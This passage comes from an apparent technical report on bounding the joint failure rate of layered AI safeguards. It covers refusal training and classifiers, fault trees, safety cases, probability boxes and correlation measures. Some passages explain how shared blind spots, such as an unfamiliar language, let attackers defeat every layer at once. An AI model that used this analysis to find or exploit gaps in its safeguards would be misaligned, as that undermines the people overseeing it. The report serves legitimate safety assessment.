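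Salako tests whether a layer dominates by comparing its failure rate with the average that sharing would give. For the example stack, the three rates add up to 0.17, so with *k* = 2 this average is 0.085. Refusal training's rate of 0.10 is higher, so *r* is 1, and the bound is the sum of the other two rates, 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07.

Counting confirms this. Out of 1,000 requests, the two classifiers miss 20 and 50. Any request that two layers miss must get past at least one classifier, so there can be at most 70 such requests, a rate of 0.07. There are exactly 70 if the classifiers miss different requests and refusal training misses all of those too. The lower bound is zero, and independence gives 0.0078. When two flags are required, the worst case is therefore about nine times the risk under independence, compared with 200 times in the redundant arrangement and almost no difference in the series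 arrangement.

The same calculation applies to majority voting, which fails when at least two of three programs are wrong. Suppose each program fails on 50 of 1,000 inputs. Those 150 failures could fall on just 75 inputs, with each pair of programs failing together on 25 of them. The vote would then fail 7.5% of the time, although each program alone fails only 5%. If the programs failed independently, the vote would fail 0.7% of the time. So the three failure rates don't guarantee that voting is better than using one program.

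### Combining gates in a harm tree

Suppose an attacker can reach the same harmful result by two pathways and tries both on every attempt. The example stack guards the first pathway, and two other layers, with failure rates of 0.03 and 0.04, guard the second. The attacker succeeds if all the layers on at least one pathway fail, so the fault tree has an OR gate above two AND gates.

The analyst can work up the tree one gate at a time. The first AND gate lets through at most 0.02 of the attempts and the second at most 0.03. The OR gate adds these bounds, for a worst case of 0.05. If the safeguards fail independently, the two pathways let through 0.0001 and 0.0012, or about 0.0013 in total. The worst case is 38 times higher, and nearly all of that difference comes from the AND gates.

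The total reaches 0.05 only if the layers within each pathway miss the same attempts and the two pathways let through different attempts. If one set of difficult attempts defeated all five layers as often as their rates allow, the 20 attempts per thousand that got through the first pathway would be among the 30 that got through the second, and the total would be only 0.03. An analyst who assumed perfect dependence throughout the tree to be cautious would therefore underestimate the worst case by 40%.

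An AND gate's uncertainty can matter very little when a single failure dominates. One example is a fault tree for an industrial pressure tank, which Ferson and colleagues took from the *Fault Tree Handbook*. If the failures are assumed independent, the probability that the tank ruptures each time it is used is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. With no assumptions about dependence, the probability is between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

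The fault tree contains one AND gate, which requires the pressure switch to fail together with at least one of three other parts. Worst-case dependence raises the probability of that joint failure from 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, a factor of about 6,000. But the tank's overall risk rises only fourfold, because most of the risk assuming independence already came from one relay, which can cause a rupture by itself and fails with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵.

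#### When one event appears in several places

Working one gate at a time gives the tightest bounds as long as each basic event appears only once in the tree. Suppose instead that the developer protects the second pathway with the layer that misses 3% and the same output classifier that guards the first pathway, and that this classifier either catches an attempt on both pathways or misses it on both. Each AND gate now has an upper bound of 0.02, and adding these bounds at the OR gate gives 0.04. But an attempt can succeed on either pathway only if the output classifier misses it, which happens 2% of the time, so the true worst case is 0.02.

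The mistake arises because the OR gate receives only two numbers, so the calculation treats the two appearances of the classifier's miss as separate events with the same probability. To reach 0.04, the classifier would have to miss 2% of attempts on the first pathway and a different 2% on the second, which is impossible if both misses are the same event.

The result is still a valid upper bound, but it is higher than necessary. Here the analyst can tighten the bound by rewriting the tree so that the output classifier appears only once. In the rewritten tree, harm requires the classifier to miss AND either the remaining layers of the first pathway OR the remaining layer of the second to miss. Recalculating the gates gives a bound of 0.02.

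Some failure conditions can't be rewritten with AND and OR gates so that each layer appears only once. For example, "at least two of three layers miss" means that the first and second miss, or the first and third, or the second and third, so every layer appears twice. Bounding each pair and adding the results gives 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, whereas Salako's formula gives 0.07.

Finding the tightest bounds is NP-hard for trees in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large tree. Ferson and colleagues note that bounds that are valid but possibly too wide still take little computation, and that even large trees are manageable when few events repeat. Repeated events are likely in AI systems, since developers often use the same classifier or base model in several places.

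### Confidence in a safety case

The bounds also apply to arguments, such as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. If the main claim needs every smaller claim to be true, the smaller claims are in series, and the "failure rate" of each is one minus the confidence in it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, offered two simple ways to calculate confidence in the main claim. If the smaller claims are independent and together guarantee the main claim, an assessor can multiply the confidence in each. Dependent claims need a model that represents the dependence explicitly, such as a Bayesian belief network. If the smaller claims support the main claim without guaranteeing it, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested adding up the doubts and using the total as an upper limit on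 the doubt about the main claim. This "sum of doubts" is the upper Fréchet bound for an OR gate.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried both methods on part of an argument about AI and cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. It depended on three smaller claims: monitoring would detect any such attack within a day, staff would then update the safety case within five days, and the developer would take the system offline within a day of finding that the safety case no longer held. Side-claims covered the conditions under which each step was valid, bringing the total to seven components.

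With illustrative confidences such as 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 in the evidence for the three claims, multiplying gave a confidence of 0.2, while the sum of doubts gave 0 because the doubts added up to more than 1. The two methods almost agree, however, at the levels of confidence that a developer would want. To be 95% confident in the main claim, with equal confidence in all seven components, an assessor would need a confidence of 0.99286 in each by the sum of doubts and 0.99270 by the product. Dropping the independence assumption therefore raises the requirement by less than two hundredths of a percentage point. The requirement is severe because all seven components have to hold.

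The sum-of-doubts bound holds under any dependence between the claims, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence. Adding up the doubts counts every situation in which at least one claim is false, and counts it more than once if several are false, so the sum can't be lower than the probability that at least one claim is false. The sum is exact only when no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues write that it is exact when the doubts are independent, but two independent doubts of 10% give a combined doubt of 19%, not 20%, because the sum counts the 1% chance that both claims are false twice.

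Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, identify the sum of doubts as a Fréchet bound that needs "no dependency assumptions", but they no longer recommend it or the product for general use. Both methods give lower confidence as an argument gains claims, even if the extra claims make it more thorough, and both ignore the reasons for dividing the argument in a particular way.

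Their example is the argument that Barrett and colleagues studied. Its later claims describe what happens once the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, one claim is that staff update the safety case within five days *of detecting an attack*. If the assessor's confidence in each claim is already conditional on the earlier steps, multiplying these confidences applies the chain rule and gives the exact answer without assuming independence. That answer is 21.8%, leaving aside the side-claim for the main step. Summing the doubts still gives a valid lower bound of zero on confidence, but it ignores the information in the claims' wording about how they are related.

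Other safety cases use several pieces of evidence for the same claim, so the doubts form a redundant arrangement. In another example, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and that static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods' weaknesses are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. If the methods might share a blind spot, the assessor can claim only that the doubt is at most 5%, the same as with testing alone.

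## When the failure rates are themselves uncertain: intervals and probability boxes

The bounds so far use exact failure rates, but a developer has only estimates, based on a limited number of test requests that may differ from the ones users send. The example stack might be better described with ranges, with refusal training missing 5–15% of harmful requests, the input classifier 2–8% and the output classifier 1–5%.

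### Rates known only as ranges

In the formulas so far, raising a layer's failure rate never lowers the risk, so the lowest rates give the lowest possible risk and the highest rates give the highest.

| | Risk under independence | Risk under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **Redundant** (harm needs all three misses) | 0.00001 to 0.0006 | 0 to 0.05 |
| **Series** (one miss is enough) | 0.078 to 0.257 | 0.05 to 0.28 |

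In the redundant arrangement, the result under independence varies by a factor of 60 because the rates are uncertain, but the worst case is still 83 times the top of that range. The worst case equals the smallest of the three upper limits, so it has risen from 0.02 to 0.05. Further testing might lower it if done on either classifier, but not on refusal training, because that layer misses at least 5% of requests.

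Calculating with ranges can give too wide a result when a formula uses the same rate twice. The probability that at least one of two independent layers misses is *a* + *b* − *ab*. If an analyst puts the ranges for refusal training and the input classifier into that expression, the lower limit combines low rates in the sum with high rates in the product, and the result is 0.058 to 0.229. Ferson and colleagues recommend the equivalent expression 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which uses each rate once and gives the correct range, 0.069 to 0.218.

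The result is also only as trustworthy as the ranges. If each range is a 95% confidence interval, the chance that at least one of the three misses its true rate could be as high as 15%.

### From a range to a probability box

A range doesn't specify how likely each value inside it is, and many analysts treat all the values as equally likely. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, illustrate the problem with a question posted to a mailing list for risk analysts: if one quantity lies between 2 and 4 and another between 3 and 5, what is their sum? Half of those who replied assumed independent, uniform distributions and got a triangular distribution from 5 to 9, with more than two-thirds of the probability between 6.1 and 7.9. The other half answered only that the sum lies between 5 and 9. Ferson and Siegrist agree with the second group, because nothing in the question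 implies that 7 is more likely than 5.

Analysts often know more about a quantity than its range, but not its full distribution. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of curves that bound the quantity's unknown cumulative distribution, which gives, for each value *x*, the probability that the quantity is at most *x*. The slant of the curves shows how much the quantity varies, and the gap between them shows how much the analyst doesn't know. A range is a p-box in which one curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the lower end and the other does so at the upper end. If the analyst knows the distribution exactly, the two curves coincide.

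Suppose a layer's miss rate changes from week to week as the requests change. An analyst could build a p-box for it in several ways.

To build a probability box from data, the analyst measures the failure rate in many weeks, plots the share of weeks with a rate of at most *x*, and draws a Kolmogorov–Smirnov confidence band around the curve. With 100 measurements, the 95% band extends about 13 percentage points above and below the curve. This method assumes that the measurements are independent, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

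**From a mean and a range.** If the rate lies between *L* and *U* and has mean μ, the curves are

$$\underline{F}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{x-L}\;\;(\mu\le x<U),\qquad \overline{F}(x)=\frac{U-\mu}{U-x}\;\;(L\le x<\mu)$$

The lower curve is 0 below the mean, and the upper curve is 1 from the mean upwards. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) uses these formulas for the cost of a disease outbreak. If an input classifier has a miss rate between 2% and 8% with a mean of 5%, the formulas show that the rate could be 7% or higher in up to 60% of weeks. To reach that limit, the rate would have to be 7% in 60% of weeks and 2% in the rest, which keeps the mean at 5%.

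**From expert quantiles.** An expert might say that refusal training always misses between 5% and 15% of requests, and misses more than 10% in half of all weeks. The probability that the miss rate is at most *x* is between 0 and 0.5 for any *x* between 5% and 10%, and between 0.5 and 1 for any *x* between 10% and 15%. Each additional quantile adds a step to the bounding curves and narrows the box.

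None of these methods corrects for bad evidence. As Iskandar notes, bounds built from biased or unrepresentative data can mislead however wide they are.

### Kolmogorov's question and Makarov's answer

A p-box describes one quantity, but a developer may need to add the harm from several pathways or multiply several rates. Dependency bounds analysis does this without assuming anything about how the quantities depend on each other. It grew out of Andrey Kolmogorov's question: if we know the distributions of *X* and *Y* but not their dependence, how low and how high can the probability that *X* + *Y* is at most *z* be?

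Makarov and Rüschendorf answered the question independently in the early 1980s. If *F* and *G* are the cumulative distributions of *X* and *Y*, the bounds are

$$\sup_{x+y=z}\max\{F(x)+G(y)-1,\;0\}\;\le\;P(X+Y\le z)\;\le\;\inf_{x+y=z}\min\{F(x)+G(y),\;1\}$$

Here "sup" and "inf" mean the largest and smallest values over all ways of splitting *z* into two parts, *x* and *y*.

Both bounds follow from the Fréchet bounds on events. For any split of *z* into *x* + *y*, if *X* is at most *x* AND *Y* is at most *y*, their sum is at most *z*. The probability of this AND event is at least *F*(*x*) + *G*(*y*) − 1. This holds for every split, so the analyst can use the split that gives the highest lower bound. The sum can be at most *z* only if *X* is at most *x* OR *Y* is at most *y*, since it would otherwise exceed *z*. The probability of this OR event is at most *F*(*x*) + *G*(*y*), so the analyst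 uses the split that gives the lowest upper bound.

For yes-or-no events, the formula reduces to the Fréchet bound. Let *X* be 1 if refusal training misses a request and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* the same way for the input classifier. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, the split *x* = 1, *y* = 0 gives 1 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.95. *X* + *Y* is therefore at most 1 for at least 95% of requests, so at most 5% of requests get past both layers.

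Williamson and Downs (1990) turned the formulas into an algorithm that a computer can run on p-boxes:

1. Cut the probability scale into equal slices, say 100, and store each curve as a list of percentiles. Round outwards, so that the stored box always contains the true one.
2. To find the highest possible median of the sum, add the 50th percentile of *X* to the 100th of *Y*, the 51st to the 99th, and so on, and keep the smallest total. Use the right-hand curve of each box, which gives the larger values.
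3. To find the lowest possible median, pair percentiles that add up to 50, take them from the left-hand curves, and keep the largest total.
4. Repeat this for every other percentile. The results form a new p-box, ready for the next calculation.

Products of positive quantities work the same way, with multiplication in place of addition. Ferson and Siegrist note that the algorithm takes less computation than a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values and usually assumes independence.

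Zhang and Richardson (2024) prove in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* that Makarov's bounds for a sum are the tightest possible at any single value of *z*. But they found that Williamson and Downs's lower bound for a difference can be looser than necessary when the distributions have jumps, as those of yes-or-no variables do.

### Why perfect correlation is not always the worst case

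Suppose that two misuse pathways each cause between 0 and $1 million of harm a year, with every amount equally likely. The developer wants to know how often the total could reach various limits:

| Dependence between the two losses | At least $1m | At least $1.5m | At least $1.8m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Perfect positive (always equal) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Perfect negative (always add up to $1m) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
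| Worst case for each limit | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

For the $1.5 million limit, *F*(*x*) is *x*, so every split of 1.5 into two parts no larger than 1 gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The total is therefore at most $1.5 million at least half the time, but it could reach $1.5 million the other half of the time.

In one such pattern, the second loss is $1.5 million minus the first in years when the first is above $0.5 million, and $0.5 million minus the first in other years. Each loss is still equally likely to take any value up to $1 million, but the total is always either $1.5 million or $0.5 million, each half the time. Perfect correlation reaches the limit less often because it pairs the largest losses with each other. Two losses of $0.9 million go far over the limit. The worst-case pattern instead pairs a $0.9 million loss with a $0.6 million one, so the other large loss can help reach the limit in a different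 year.

The correlation in this pattern is 0.5, but an analyst who ran a standard simulation with every correlation from −1 to 1 would still miss the pattern, because such simulations explore only one family of dependence patterns, as Ferson and Siegrist explain. Ferson and colleagues criticise authors who treat the result under perfect correlation as an upper bound on risk. For two events at an AND gate, perfect dependence is the worst case because it makes the events overlap as much as possible. But two amounts can be paired in endlessly many ways, so perfect correlation may not give the highest risk.

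The worst pattern also depends on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose the developer has insurance for the first $1.5 million and wants to know the average uninsured loss. This is $62,500 a year with perfect correlation, but zero in the pattern that reaches $1.5 million half the time, because the total never goes higher in that pattern. Chaudhary and Khandelwal (2026), in *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables*, use an ordering of distributions which implies that perfect correlation is the worst case for the average uninsured loss.

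The gap between independence and the worst case grows with the number of pathways. With ten pathways of the same kind and a limit of $7.5 million, the total reaches the limit in about 0.25% of years if the losses are independent, 25% if they are perfectly correlated, and 50% in the worst case. The worst case occurs, for example, when the ten pathways form five pairs that each follow the pattern above and all five pairs are high in the same years. No pattern gives a higher percentage, because each loss averages only $0.75 million over its worst half of years.

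### When the estimates share an error

The earlier example of two classifiers with one unknown miss rate showed that uncertainty about the rates can raise the expected joint failure rate even if the layers fail independently. The effect grows with the uncertainty. If the shared rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, instead of 0.02 or 0.08, the mean joint failure rate rises from 0.0034 to 0.0041, while the product of the mean rates stays at 0.0025. For uncertain rates *P* and *Q*, the general rule is

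$$E[PQ]=E[P]\,E[Q]+\mathrm{Cov}(P,Q)$$

The covariance here describes how errors in the two estimates vary together, and it adds 0.0016 to the product of the means. With three layers that share the rate, the mean joint failure rate is 0.000365, almost three times the product of the means. Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failures has the same form, but its covariance describes how difficulty varies across requests.

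If each rate is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, but the analyst doesn't know how the two are related, the mean joint failure rate could be anywhere from 0.0009 to 0.0041. The low figure applies if one rate is always 0.01 when the other is 0.09. The high figure is more plausible when both estimates share a source of error, such as the lenient grader described earlier. Iskandar lists shared data sources and shared expert judgements among the reasons estimates depend on each other.

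An analyst who uses only the ranges avoids this problem. If each rate lies between 0.01 and 0.09, the product lies between 0.0001 and 0.0081, however the errors in the estimates are related. Ferson and colleagues find that the relation between the errors usually doesn't affect the range of the result when the analyst has only a range for one of the two quantities. But multiplying the rates still assumes that the layers fail independently, whatever their true rates are. Without that assumption, the joint failure rate could be as high as 0.09.

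Engineers have begun to use dependency bounds analysis on errors that estimates share. Nikolov and Hristov presented such a method in 2026 in *Imprecise probabilistic subset simulation for rigorous bounding of the failure probability*. Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare failure by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of more common events, each conditional on the one before. An earlier version for simulators with uncertain output treated the errors in those probabilities as independent, although each stage starts from samples produced by the previous one. Nikolov and Hristov dropped that assumption and calculated a p-box for the product.

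Nikolov and Hristov repeated the analysis 100 times on a test problem with a failure probability of about 0.0066. The new method's 95% intervals contained this value in 51 of the runs, compared with fewer than 10 for the earlier method. Dropping the independence assumption helped a great deal, but coverage was still well short of 95%. They suspect the shortfall comes from the sampling procedure that both methods share. If the samples give a poor estimate at one stage, allowing for every pattern of dependence won't correct it.

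### Wide boxes and impossible distributions

The most common complaint about p-boxes is that they grow too wide to guide decisions. This happens with the ten pathways because the algorithm adds two quantities at a time and doesn't keep track of which patterns of dependence it used in earlier steps. By the tenth pathway, it gives a valid but uninformative upper bound of 100% on the chance of reaching $7.5 million, although the true worst case is 50%.

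Wide bounds also make it hard to choose between designs. Iskandar describes a rule called interval dominance, under which one option beats another only if its worst expected result is better than the other's best. This rule can never favour one redundant stack over another when their layers usually work, because the lowest possible risk for every such stack is zero. A more cautious rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, does give an answer, but for redundant stacks it compares them only by the best layer in each.

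Ferson and colleagues reply that a result too wide to support a decision is a reason to collect more evidence. An analyst can also assume independence only for the pairs of quantities where there is good reason to believe it.

Uncertainty about dependence sometimes adds little to the width of the bounds. Iskandar studied a model in which an inspector tests ten animals before allowing a herd into a country. It used p-boxes for the infection rate and the cost of an outbreak, and exact distributions for two measures of the test's accuracy. With all four inputs independent, the chance that the expected loss exceeded 3 million was between 0 and 0.477. The widest of the eleven scenarios made no assumption about how the infection rate and cost depended on the two accuracy measures, and it raised the upper limit only to 0.525. Most of the width came from not knowing the infection rate and the cost,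 so learning more about dependence would hardly have narrowed the bounds.

The smaller differences in Iskandar's results are probably numerical error. In one comparison, dropping an assumption reduced the highest possible median loss from 3.024 million to 2.968 million, but exact bounds can't get narrower when the analyst assumes less. The method also requires a lot of computation for models that can't be broken into simple sums and products. With 20 uncertain inputs and only five slices for each, the computer would have to examine about 95 trillion combinations.

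Critics also object that a p-box can contain distributions that no pattern of dependence could produce. For the two pathways with losses of up to $1 million, the box includes a total that is equally likely to take any value between $1 million and $2 million, and so averages $1.5 million. The real total must average $1 million, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are related.

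Chaudhary and Khandelwal worked out exactly which distributions are possible for two such losses. Their simplest condition says that, for any η between 0 and 1,

$$P(S\ge 2\eta)+P(S\ge 1+\eta)\le 2(1-\eta)$$

where *S* is the total in millions of dollars. With η = 0.5, the chance of reaching $1 million and the chance of reaching $1.5 million can't add up to more than 1. Separately, the first can be as high as 1 and the second as high as 0.5, so the two worst cases can't occur under the same pattern of dependence. A similar problem affects a p-box for several quantities at once. *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) shows that such a box is in general only an outer approximation, which contains everything possible and some things that are not.

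The impossible distributions don't matter if the developer needs a bound for only one limit, because some possible pattern of dependence reaches that bound. They matter when an analyst combines bounds for several limits, for example by averaging over a whole curve. For the two pathways, averaging this way would give a range of $0.5 million to $1.5 million for the average total. The analyst can avoid this problem by calculating the average separately and storing it with the box, which Ferson and Siegrist's definition of a p-box allows.

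Some statisticians object to p-boxes on principle. Dennis Lindley held that probability was the only sound way to think about uncertainty, and critics who share his view argue that an analyst who reports a p-box hasn't done the work of choosing a distribution. Ferson and Siegrist answer that this view depends on the completeness axiom, which they reject. The axiom requires a rational person to be able to say, for any two events, which is more probable or that they are equally probable. Without it, someone who knows only that the example stack's joint failure rate lies between 0 and 0.05 may decline to say whether a joint failure is more or less likely than an event with a probability of 0.01.

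## Narrowing the bounds with the sign or strength of dependence

An analyst who cannot assume independence can still use partial knowledge to narrow the bounds. The analyst may know the sign of the dependence, which is whether the layers tend to miss the same requests or different ones. The analyst may also know a limit on how strong that tendency is, or on how often a request arrives that could defeat every layer.

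### Knowing only the sign

Ferson and colleagues take from Williamson the idea of using a known sign to cut off one end of each Fréchet range. For two positively dependent events with probabilities *a* and *b*, the limits become

$$ab \le P(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(a,b), \qquad \max(a,b) \le P(A \text{ or } B) \le 1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

Negative dependence cuts off the other end. If one sign holds for all three layers of the example stack together, the limits are:

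| Dependence between failures | Redundant arrangement | Series arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 to 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Positive | 0.0001 to 0.02 | 0.10 to 0.162 |
| Negative | 0 to 0.0001 | 0.162 to 0.17 |

Knowing that dependence is positive doesn't lower the worst case for redundant layers. It only shows that the best case is the product, 1 in 10,000. Negative dependence would cut the worst case by a factor of 200, but it is much harder to establish.

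The sign can depend on how people use a system as well as how engineers built it. Berleant and Zhang (2004), in *Bounding the Times to Failure of 2-Component Systems*, describe conference rooms with two lights, each with its switch by a different door. If some users turn on both lights because they like bright rooms, the bulbs wear out together. If users turn on only the light by the door they came in through, one bulb wears while the other is off, and their lifetimes are negatively correlated.

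The best argument for positive dependence between safeguards is that some inputs are hard for several of them, as in the earlier example of softly worded requests. Yang describes a stack of seven jailbreak defences that provides some evidence for this. Failures were positively correlated in all fifteen pairs of defences that could be measured, and almost all of the correlation disappeared among prompts of similar difficulty.

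The argument does not hold if something that defeats one layer makes another more effective. For example, a string of random characters might get a request past refusal training but make that request easy for an input classifier to spot. Training one classifier on the requests that another misses also shifts the dependence towards negative.

### Three layers need more than three positive pairs

Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, 6 get past both refusal training and the input classifier, 3 get past refusal training and the output classifier, and 2 get past both classifiers. If the layers were independent, we would expect 5, 2 and 1, so every pair of layers is positively dependent. But if those 11 requests are all different, none gets past all three layers, and the product of the three layers' failure rates is no longer a lower limit on the system's failure rate.

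*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Three stages each fail half the time, and each pair fails together 27% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected under independence. Even so, all three could fail together as rarely as 4% of the time or as often as 27%, compared with 12.5% under independence.

Li therefore requires the failures to be *associated*. This means that covariance is zero or more for every pair of scores that never decrease when another layer fails, such as the number of failures and whether all the layers failed. Li proves that, under this condition, the product of the layers' failure probabilities is a lower limit on system risk for redundant layers, and the independence result is an upper limit for layers in series. The shared-difficulty argument establishes association for any number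 of layers, provided that a single feature accounts for the dependence and every layer does worse as that feature increases.

Association is the strongest form of positive dependence considered in *On the association and other forms of positive dependence for Feller processes* (2018), and a weaker form is enough for the limits in the table. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) defines two versions of this weaker form. Applied to misses, upper orthant dependence means that the probability that all layers miss is at least the product of their miss rates, which gives the redundant limit. Lower orthant dependence means that the probability that all layers catch is at least the product of their catch rates, which gives the series limit. The two conditions are equivalent for two layers, but with three an analyst has to justify each one separately.

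### Measuring strength with the phi coefficient

For two layers, the phi coefficient and the two failure rates determine the joint failure rate exactly:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If every miss is scored as 1 and every catch as 0, phi is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' scores. Their covariance is the joint failure rate minus the product of the two layers' failure rates, and the variance of each layer's scores is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is that layer's failure rate. Substituting these into the definition of correlation and rearranging gives the identity.

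For refusal training and the input classifier, the square root is 0.065. If 30 requests per thousand get past both, phi is 0.025 divided by 0.065, or 0.38. A developer who could show that phi was at most 0.2 would reduce the upper limit for this pair from 5% to 1.8%.

A phi that looks negligible can matter a great deal when failures are rare. Here are the results for two equally good layers with a phi of 0.1:

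| Failure rate of each layer | Product | Joint failure rate | Joint rate ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.019 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00109 | 10.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 101 |

When both layers have the failure rate *p*, the second misses a fraction *p* + φ(1 − *p*) of the requests that get past the first. If φ is 0.1, this fraction is at least 10%, so the second layer can reduce risk by a factor of ten at most, even if it misses only one request in a million overall. If each layer misses 0.1% of requests, the rate at which both miss is within a factor of two of the product of their failure rates only if φ is below about 0.001.

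Li works through an example with two stages that each fail 5% of the time and a phi of 0.298, the average measured in a system for classifying network attacks. The chance that both fail rises from 0.25% under independence to 1.67%, while the chance that at least one fails falls from 9.75% to 8.3%.

### Why phi values are hard to compare

Phi can reach 1 only if two layers have the same failure rate. Otherwise it is highest when every request that the better layer misses also gets past the worse one. If *p*₁ is the smaller rate, the ceiling is

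$$\varphi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

The maximum phi is 0.69 for refusal training and the input classifier, with rates of 0.10 and 0.05, but only 0.43 for refusal training and the output classifier, with rates of 0.10 and 0.02. A phi of 0.43 would therefore be the worst case for the second pair but well below the maximum for the first.

Phi's lower limit also depends on the failure rates. For refusal training and the input classifier, phi can't fall below −0.076, because at that point no request gets past both. A value of −0.05 would mean that the layers failed together only about a third as often as independent layers would, even though it looks like almost no correlation.

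Applying one pair of events' correlation to another pair can give an impossible result. Ferson and colleagues show that for events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of −1 would give a joint probability of −0.124. The lowest possible correlation for those events is −0.339. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) ranks pairs of events by strength of dependence only when the individual probabilities in one pair match those in the other.

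Unequal failure rates can reverse a comparison of phi between pairs, because they lower the highest value phi can reach. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran pairs of AI agents on 6,000 tasks in each condition. Phi was 0.75 for agents using different models from the same company and 0.82 for agents using models from different companies. The same-company agents failed 39% and 51% of the time, so their phi could be at most 0.79. The other pair failed 38% and 37% of the time, which allowed a phi of up to 0.98. The same-company pair therefore had the lower phi but was closer to its maximum.

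Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the odds ratio for such comparisons. It is the odds that one agent fails when the other has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the other has succeeded. It has no upper limit, even when the agents fail at different rates. The ratio was about 132 for the same-company pair and 107 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance. To calculate the risk of a particular stack, though, an analyst needs the joint failure rate, which they can work out from either measure if the report also gives the individual failure rates.

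The choice of test labels can also produce a high phi. Li's system first classified network traffic and then named the attack technique. In the original test, the second label was just another name for the first in all 20,958 samples, so a failure at one stage almost guaranteed a failure at the other, and the correlation was nearly 1. When Li gave the second stage a separate task, the average correlation fell to 0.30.

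### Correlation says much less about amounts of harm

Phi is enough to describe the dependence between two events, but two continuous quantities, such as the annual losses from two misuse pathways, can have the same correlation under many patterns of dependence. Ferson and colleagues find that knowing the correlation often barely narrows the bounds on a sum, especially for extreme totals.

In one example, two quantities were each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25. Knowing that their correlation was zero barely narrowed the bounds on their sum compared with knowing nothing about their dependence, and did not narrow them at all in the tails. Knowing that the correlation was 0.5 narrowed the bounds only slightly more. Zero correlation is a much weaker condition than independence because many forms of dependence also satisfy it.

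In the earlier example of two pathways that each cost up to $1 million a year, the worst pattern of dependence for a $1.5 million limit has a correlation of 0.5. Learning that the correlation was exactly 0.5 therefore wouldn't lower the worst case.

Berleant and Zhang include a correlation in their bounds by dividing the possible failure times of two components into intervals, which form the rows and columns of a grid. A computer then searches for the allocations of probability to the cells that give the highest and lowest risk. The row and column totals must match each component's own distribution. The correlation adds another constraint, which narrows the bounds but still leaves a range of possible risks.

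Knowing the sign of the dependence also has limited value here. Two amounts are *positively quadrant dependent* if, for every pair of limits, both amounts stay within their limits at least as often as they would under independence. A positive correlation, even one of 0.999, doesn't guarantee this. If losses from the two pathways meet this condition, the highest possible chance of losing at least $1.5 million falls from 50% to 44%. For at least $1.8 million, it falls only from 20% to 19%.

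### Putting a cap on common causes

An analyst may find it easier to limit the *circumstances* in which layers fail together than to estimate a correlation. Suppose that the layers of the example stack fail independently except on a small set of requests, such as those in a language that none of the layers handles well. If this set makes up at most 0.5% of harmful requests, the worst case is that every layer misses all of them. Adding the joint failures on the remaining requests gives

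$$P(\text{all miss}) \le 0.005 + \frac{0.10\times0.05\times0.02}{0.995^2} \approx 0.0051$$

The division accounts for the case where all of a layer's misses fall outside the set, which would make its failure rate there slightly higher than its overall rate. The bound is about a quarter of the 0.02 that applies under any dependence, but 51 times the product. Nearly all of it comes from the cap, so halving the cap would almost halve the bound, while adding another independent layer would barely change it. Ferson and colleagues make the same point about industrial systems. If one cause can disable every component, the risk of system failure cannot be lower than the risk of that cause.

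The cap limits how often the dangerous circumstances arise, with the worst case assumed whenever they do. It differs from a beta factor, which assigns a share of each component's failures to common causes.

The assumption about the remaining 99.5% of requests is harder to defend. If difficulty still varies among them, the layers may fail together more often than calculated. An attacker can also make the cap wrong, because a language that appears in 0.5% of past requests could appear in every request from someone who has discovered that it defeats the stack. To use the cap against attackers, a developer would have to limit how often attackers can find and use such a weakness, rather than how often it arises in ordinary traffic.

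### Confidence that a pair is not worse than independent

An assessor may be fairly confident, but not certain, that two safeguards fail together no more often than independent ones would. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how to turn that confidence into a bound on risk.

Littlewood and Povyakalo developed the method after talking to engineers who were licensing a protection system with two redundant channels. The system had to fail on no more than one demand in a million. The engineers claimed failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 for the channels and multiplied them to reach the target. They believed that both rates were pessimistic enough to make up for some positive dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that nobody had shown whether the pessimism about each channel was large enough to offset the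 optimism about joint failures.

They ask the assessor for one number, the probability *d* that the joint failure rate is higher than the product. They call this the doubt that the channels are "not worse than independent". They argue that an assessor might reasonably be 90% sure that dependence is zero or negative, but not 90% sure that it is exactly zero, because independence is a single point on a continuous scale.

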